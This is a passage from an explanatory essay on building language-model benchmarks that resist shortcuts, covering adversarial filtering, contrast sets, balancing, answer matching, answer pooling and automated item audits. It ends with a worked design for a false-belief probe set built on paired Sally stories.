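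In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used AFLite to filter four benchmarks with 18 different models. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests for almost all models. But the ranking of the other models changed with the choice of filter, and a model nearly always fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model. In the two inference benchmarks, human annotators had disagreed more on the items that remained, and this disagreement was greater when the filtering model was stronger. Some of these items may be hard, but others are probably ambiguous or mislabeled.

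Similarly, when Ovcharov hid the question, ten of his first twelve models chose the same option as Haiku on 42% to 53% of the items he had kept. Independent choices would match about 25% of the time. The filter had kept items on which Haiku tends to choose a wrong option, so models with similar tendencies also lose points.

Phang and colleagues argue that unstable rankings are to be expected and need not mean that the filter is unfair. With the strongest filter, every model scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI, where guessing gets 33%. When scores are that close, a few items can change a model's rank. They also suggest that items on which people disagree could be useful if models had to predict the spread of human answers.

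Another defense is that models share many of their shortcuts, so filtering with a weak model can remove cues that a stronger one would use. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with a much weaker model than RoBERTa, RoBERTa's accuracy without the premise fell from 72.0% to 53.6%. This defense is weaker for the judges' examination, because the stronger models probably used knowledge that the weaker one lacked.

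Goel mainly objects to aiming for a low score at launch. The filtering model may fail an item because it has not learned to use the cue, so the item stays in the benchmark. Developers will later train models on similar questions, and those models may learn the cue. On VSI-Bench, training on 10,000 questions from the same templates raised the video model's score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Goel wants benchmark developers to try to raise the score themselves before release, by training small models or asking a coding agent to look for exploits, and then remove any shortcuts they find. Brown and colleagues' text-only model is one way to do this.

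Ovcharov recommends that those who still filter with existing models use several from different companies and accept that fewer items will survive. Phang and colleagues also suggest a mixture of models, but note that this would not solve the problem of ambiguous items. *SLU-2K* (2026), a benchmark for sign language translation, adds a check for those. The developers keep a question only if it is difficult for two language models that do not have the sentence it is about, and a model that does have the sentence then answers it correctly. This should catch many ambiguous or mislabeled questions, but it also removes any sound question that is too hard for the checking model.

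## Writing items that shortcuts do not solve

Deleting guessable items leaves the ones that a particular classifier or model failed to guess. Benchmark writers can instead write items on which certain shortcuts cannot work for any model, but they have to decide in advance which shortcuts to block.

### Writing a contrast pair

A contrast pair consists of a finished item and a copy changed as little as possible so that a different answer is correct. The unchanged parts, such as the names, the topic and most of the wording, appear once with each answer. A rule that relies only on those parts gets one item right and the other wrong.

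Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, did this for ten existing benchmarks, sometimes writing several variants of one item. Researchers who knew each benchmark well, usually its developers, made the edits. For a test of grammatical analysis, they changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency". The "with" phrase modifies "talks" in the first sentence and "demanded" in the second. The researchers did not test their edits on a model as they wrote, because that would have skewed the items toward that model's particular mistakes.

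These are the results for five of the ten benchmarks, each with a leading system of the time. The last column counts a set only if the system got the original item and all its variants right.

| Benchmark | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a passage) | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
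| NLVR2 (statements about two photographs) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Grammar (where a phrase belongs) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The last column is hard to compare across rows because the sets differ in size. A BoolQ set has about six items, so random guessing would get fewer than 2% of the sets right, and 59% is well above chance. The grammar sets are pairs with two plausible answers per item, so guessing would get 25%. The system's 17.3% means it usually gave both sentences in a pair the same analysis, as if the words "demanded talks with" were enough to determine it. A parser of the same type had scored 95.7% on a standard collection of sentences.

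Edited items might be harder than the originals, so the researchers tested each other on four of the benchmarks. Their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items. The largest fall was on Quoref, a reading test on which the system lost 15.1 points. Greater difficulty could therefore explain nearly half of the system's drop on Quoref, but it explains almost none of its drop on film reviews.

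Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand items, but grammatical edits took 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can only show that a system fails. Editors cannot write every possible variant, so a system that passes may still fail on one they left out.

### When the edit becomes the cue

Crowd workers can write the edits too. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid them 65 cents per revision to reverse the verdict of a film review, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. One worker turned a "thoroughly captivating" thriller into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one. Other workers took items from the inference benchmark SNLI and rewrote each premise twice, so that the same hypothesis appeared with all three labels.

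A classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 69.0% of the original SNLI items right, but only 15.4% of those with a rewritten premise. It gives a hypothesis the same label whatever the premise says, and each premise was rewritten twice, once to fit each of the other two labels. If the classifier's label is right for the original item, it is therefore wrong for both rewritten versions. For the other 31% of hypotheses, the label is right for one of the two rewritten versions, so the expected accuracy on rewritten items is half of 31%, or 15.5%, close to the measured figure.

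The film reviews show that this protection is limited. A classifier that weighs single words, trained on about 1,700 original reviews, got 80.0% of other originals right but only 51.0% of the revised ones, which is no better than guessing. When the same kind of classifier was trained on revised reviews, it got 91.2% of other revised reviews right. The revised reviews were therefore easier for it than the originals, probably because the workers kept inserting the same words, such as "great" and "amazing". BERT could also tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

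Inserting the same word again and again would ruin a set of Sally stories. If the writer turns every false-belief story into a true-belief story by having Sally look through a window, the word "window" gives the answer away. A safer pair uses exactly the same words in a different order:

> Sally puts her ball in the basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the ball to the box. Sally comes back and watches Anne.
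>
> Sally puts her ball in the basket and leaves the room. Sally comes back and watches Anne. Anne moves the ball to the box.

Sally thinks the ball is in the basket in the first story and in the box in the second. Both stories use the same words the same number of times, so a program that counts single words must give the same answer to both and get exactly one right.

### How far to balance

A balanced set extends the idea from pairs to a whole collection, so that each feature appears equally often with each answer. VQA 2.0, a benchmark of questions about images, is an early example. Its developers added a second image with a different answer for each question in the original VQA. *Competency Problems* sets a stricter standard, that no single word should predict the answer.

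Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that even this standard leaves shortcuts in place. In their example, a training set has only four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, but a program can still memorize the phrases without learning what "not" does. It will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

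Dataset designers can also balance two-word combinations, then three-word combinations, and so on. Once the combinations are as long as the texts, however, a fully balanced set has to contain each text with both labels, which leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing combinations of some intermediate length would remove all the shortcuts and keep enough of the signal.

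They also doubt that such a point is desirable. Readers constantly rely on defaults, such as the assumption that people are pleased to receive a gift. This default is sometimes wrong, but a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should use it. A model trained on data in which half the gifts cause disappointment would learn not to use it.

This argument is mainly about training data and applies less strongly to tests. A test does not have to teach anything, so its writer can balance only the features that a rival explanation relies on. The point about defaults still matters, though. If half the people in a test dislike their gifts, the score does not estimate how often a system would be right about ordinary gifts. The same is true of a set of false-belief stories in which Sally is misinformed half the time, since most people looking for a ball are presumably misinformed less often.

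### Generating items from templates

A program can produce thousands of Sally stories by filling in templates. It should vary the names, the containers, the wording of the question and the order of the options, all independently of the answer. The safest way to do this is to produce one story with each answer for every combination of these settings, so that any rule based only on the settings scores exactly 50%.

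Choosing the settings at random is weaker, because features often correlate with the answer by chance in small sets. With 80 stories, a two-valued feature, such as which option comes first, will match the answer in at least 60% or at most 40% of the stories about 9% of the time. With twenty independent features, at least one will be this lopsided about 86% of the time.

Changing the names and numbers in a story does not change its structure, so some whole templates should be kept out of any data that a system might train on. After extra training on some HANS sentence types, BERT failed on types that the training had left out. Testing it with new names in the old templates would not have exposed those failures.

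The generator can also introduce a pattern, as in the video benchmark where more than half of the counting questions had the answer 2. Items written by language models can contain patterns too. Chandak and colleagues examined YourBench, a tool that uses a language model to write questions and options from a document. Its developers had used it to make a replica of the exam benchmark MMLU. A classifier trained on the options alone got 61% of the replica right, compared with 39% of the original. A template program, at least, is easy to fix. Developers can correct the program and generate the set again, which keeps the coverage that deleting items would lose.

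### Letting the model write the answer

Removing the answer options also removes any cues they contain, but it makes replies harder to score because a correct answer can take many forms. In answer matching, the tested model sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This comparison does not require knowing whether the reference answer is true or how to solve the problem.

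Chandak and colleagues compared several scoring methods on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark where a program can check free-form answers exactly. The table shows how well each method agreed with that program, measured by Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement, like Cohen's kappa.

| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model | 0.97 |
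| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The figure for multiple choice is low because choosing an answer is an easier task than producing one, not because the format is a noisy measure of the same thing. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the item right only when it could see the options.

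For questions with answers in words, two people graded four models' replies to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best of the models used to check replies against reference answers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other. This level of agreement is recent. Checking answers with Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, was hardly better than using multiple choice.

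Evaluating 17 models by matching cost about the same in total as multiple choice, or less, even with the extra model that matching requires. The tested models wrote longer replies when they had options, because they often solved the problem first and then started again if their answer was not on the list.

Converting a multiple-choice benchmark to free-form answers reduces its coverage, because many questions make sense only with their options, as in "Which of these is true?", and others have several right answers. Removing these questions cut the two benchmarks by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics. On the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions, accuracy fell by over 20% without the options, and the best model tested scored 60%. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague reply or a list of answers, so they suggest reporting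 multiple-choice scores as well.

Asking for free answers does little to prevent shortcuts in the Sally stories. The story names both containers, so the rule "name the original container" works just as well without options. Answer matching only removes cues in the options, not those in the question. The same is true of using options that only point to numbered statements in the question, as the Swiss law benchmark LEXam does.

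### Pooling the options

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, keep the options but make them harder to exploit. Their method, answer pooling, takes several questions about the same text, puts all their options into one shuffled list, and asks the model to assign one option to each question. It can use each option only once. With N questions and M options in the pool, the chance of getting the whole group right by guessing is

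(M − N)! / M!

For five questions with four options each, this is about one in 1.9 million. A guesser who answered them separately would get all five right once in 1,024 attempts.

The method needs no new questions and no new labels. Eltahir and colleagues applied it to eight benchmarks and tested 18 models, with extended reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level. Every model did worse with the pool. These are three results on QuALITY, which asks about long articles and stories:

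| Model | Separate questions | Pooled options | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 |

Eltahir and colleagues call the lost points "elimination credit", meaning points that a model had earned by ruling out implausible options instead of recognizing the right one. The pool of options might also be harder just because it is long, so they tested this by filling it with correct answers to unrelated questions. Five models then averaged 84.2%, compared with 59.6% with the ordinary pool and 75.8% on separate questions. The researchers conclude that the format itself does not lower scores, but unrelated answers are also much easier to reject, which could hide a drop caused by the format.

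Other figures in the paper suggest that elimination does not explain the whole drop. At least 82% of each model's choices came from the question's own four options, so Qwen2.5-7B must have picked a wrong option from those four at least 35% of the time, compared with 30% when it saw them alone. It therefore lost at least five of its 24 points by confusing the same four options.

Pooling does not force a model to read the text, either. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the QuALITY passages, models lost an average of 56% of their accuracy on separate questions and 49% with the pool. Pooling makes lucky guesses rarer, but it does not stop a model from answering items from general knowledge.

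A pool of answers makes it possible to test whether a model will say that none of them fits. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct answers to 40% of the questions and told the models that they could reply "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still gave an answer to 17% of those questions, and Qwen3-32B to 99%. Gemini also wrongly replied "none" to 20% of the questions whose answer was still in the pool.

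Pooling answer options across questions would be a mistake for the Sally stories. Suppose one question asks where the ball is and another asks where Sally thinks it is, and the only options are the basket and the box. If each option can be used only once, a model that knows where the ball is can get the other answer by elimination, without considering Sally.

### Checking how items are written

Teachers have rules for writing multiple-choice questions, and many exist to stop students from guessing. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns 19 such rules into an automatic check, in which a language model judges each item against each rule. Some rules concern shortcuts and require the options to be about equally long, fit the question grammatically and all be plausible. Others concern clarity, such as stating the problem in the question and having exactly one best answer.

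BenchMarker also checks items for contamination and shortcuts. It searches the web for each item to detect contamination. To find shortcuts, it has three strong models answer from the options alone and guess the question. It reports a shortcut if the models choose correctly but the guessed question does not match the real one.

Balepur and colleagues compared the checks with human labels:

| Check | Agreement with people | Kappa |
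|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 82% | 0.61 |
| Writing rules, AI benchmarks | 82% | 0.53 |
| Contamination | 71% | 0.44 |
| Writing rules, student exams | 86% | 0.33 |

The 86% agreement in the last row is the least impressive result, because a program that never reported a flaw would have agreed with people 93% of the time. These checks are good enough to compare benchmarks or pick out items for a person to read, but not to delete items automatically.

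BenchMarker checked samples from 12 benchmarks. It found 47% of the sampled TruthfulQA items online, and every sampled HellaSwag item had at least two writing flaws. Questions from student exams had fewer writing flaws than those written by crowd workers or language models, but more of them were online. Models scored 75% on items with two or more writing flaws and 83% on the others, so bad writing seems to lower scores more often than it inflates them.

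BenchMarker's shortcut check probably misses many shortcuts. On TruthfulQA, the models chose the correct answer from the options alone 83% of the time, but BenchMarker reported shortcuts in only 6% of the items, because the models had usually guessed the question too, and the check doesn't count that as a shortcut. A model can guess the question and still pick the answer by its style, and the audit by Namjoo and colleagues found clear style cues in TruthfulQA.

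BenchMarker shows that repairing a benchmark can introduce new flaws. The share of items with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in its harder version, MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes. The answer is "zero", but a language model had added the option "does not change", which means the same thing. Balepur and colleagues also asked three models to correct the flaws in TruthfulQA items. The share with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a flaw that the original did not.

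### A probe set for false beliefs

A small test of whether a system understands false beliefs can combine these methods. It starts with a claim specific enough to be proven false: in short stories about a moved object, the system works out what Sally has seen or heard and answers from what she therefore believes. The rival explanations are that the system gets the answers in some other way, such as naming the original container, reacting to a telltale word, checking only whether Sally was in the room, or remembering the usual story.

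The next step is to write items on which the claim and its rivals predict different answers. The pair about Sally's return, above, is half of the design. The other half is a pair in which she stays away:

> Sally puts her ball in the basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the ball to the box. She phones Tom, but not Sally, to say where it is.
>
> Sally puts her ball in the basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the ball to the box. She phones Sally, but not Tom, to say where it is.

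The correct answers are the basket and then the box, and again both stories contain the same words. If the set has equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the rivals score as follows:

| Rule | Items right | Return pairs right | Phone pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the original container | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Name the new container if anybody phones, otherwise the original | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Name the original container if Sally was out during the move, otherwise the new one | 75% | 100% | 0% |

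The return pairs exclude the first two rules but not the third, and the phone pairs exclude all three. There are 50 templates, 25 of each kind, and each produces four pairs, for a total of 200. The four pairs combine two orders of the options with two wordings of the question, which asks either where Sally thinks the ball is or where she will look for it. This excludes the shortcuts of preferring the first option and of treating "thinks" as a hint that somebody is mistaken.

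People should take the test before any system does, because their answers can reveal errors in the key. Ying and colleagues give the example of a remark that a benchmark's key calls "unsupportive", but that people rated 69 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is definitely supportive. If most readers disagree with the key on a Sally story, both stories in the pair need rewriting. Checking the key this way rules it out as the reason for a system's failure. A control question, "Where is the ball now?", helps rule out the possibility that the system lost track of the story.

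The researcher should also fix the list of baselines in advance. Otherwise it is tempting to drop one that does embarrassingly well.

| Baseline | Rival it tests | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | A fixed habit | 50% of items, no pairs |
| Keyword and event rules | Telltale words or events | At most 75% of items and half the pairs |
| Trained word count | Vocabulary | 50% of items, no pairs |
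| Compression, with templates kept apart | Longer shared strings | About 50% of items |
| Partial input, with the story hidden | Memory of the usual story, cues in the options | 50% of items, no pairs |
| Null system: an empty reply, or one naming both containers | Careless scoring | 0% |

The partial-input test is worth running in more than one way. A program that sees only the last sentence would solve every return pair as written above, because the story ends with Anne's move only if Sally is there to watch it. Ending both stories with the same neutral sentence removes that cue. If a compression baseline scores well, adding neutral sentences between the events should help too.

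The main result is the share of pairs with both answers right, compared with the best baseline. Suppose a system solves 88% of the return pairs and 76% of the phone pairs, or 82% overall. The best rule solves 50%, so the margin is 32 points. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( (v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] )

where n is the number of pairs, m the number from each template, and v the variance of the difference between system and rule on a single pair, averaged over the two kinds, here 0.144. The correlation ρ measures how far pairs from one template succeed or fail together. If they are independent, the margin is 32 ± 5 points. If ρ is 0.5, it is 32 ± 8.

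A report should also give separate scores for the two kinds of pair. On the return pairs, the rule about who was in the room scores 100% and the system scores 88%, so those pairs provide no evidence that the system does more than follow that rule. All of that evidence comes from the phone pairs, where the rule scores zero.

A private set guards against memorized answers. It should contain whole templates that nobody has published, preferably by a different writer, and at least one new way for Sally to find out, such as a note or a photograph. A system that has learned the rule "out of the room, unless someone phones her" would solve all 200 public pairs but fail the pairs that use the new way. Ten private templates would be too few, because at a score of 82% and with the same correlation, their 40 pairs would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The private set should therefore be about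 as large as the public one.

Finally, the audit needs repeating as models improve, because a newer model may lead the researcher to a rule that nobody had thought of. The researcher can turn that rule into a program and run it on all 400 stories. If the program solves the phone pairs without keeping track of what Sally knows, the set needs a third kind of pair. The limit on scores with the story hidden will not change, because the two members of a pair are then identical and even a much stronger model can't average more than 50%.
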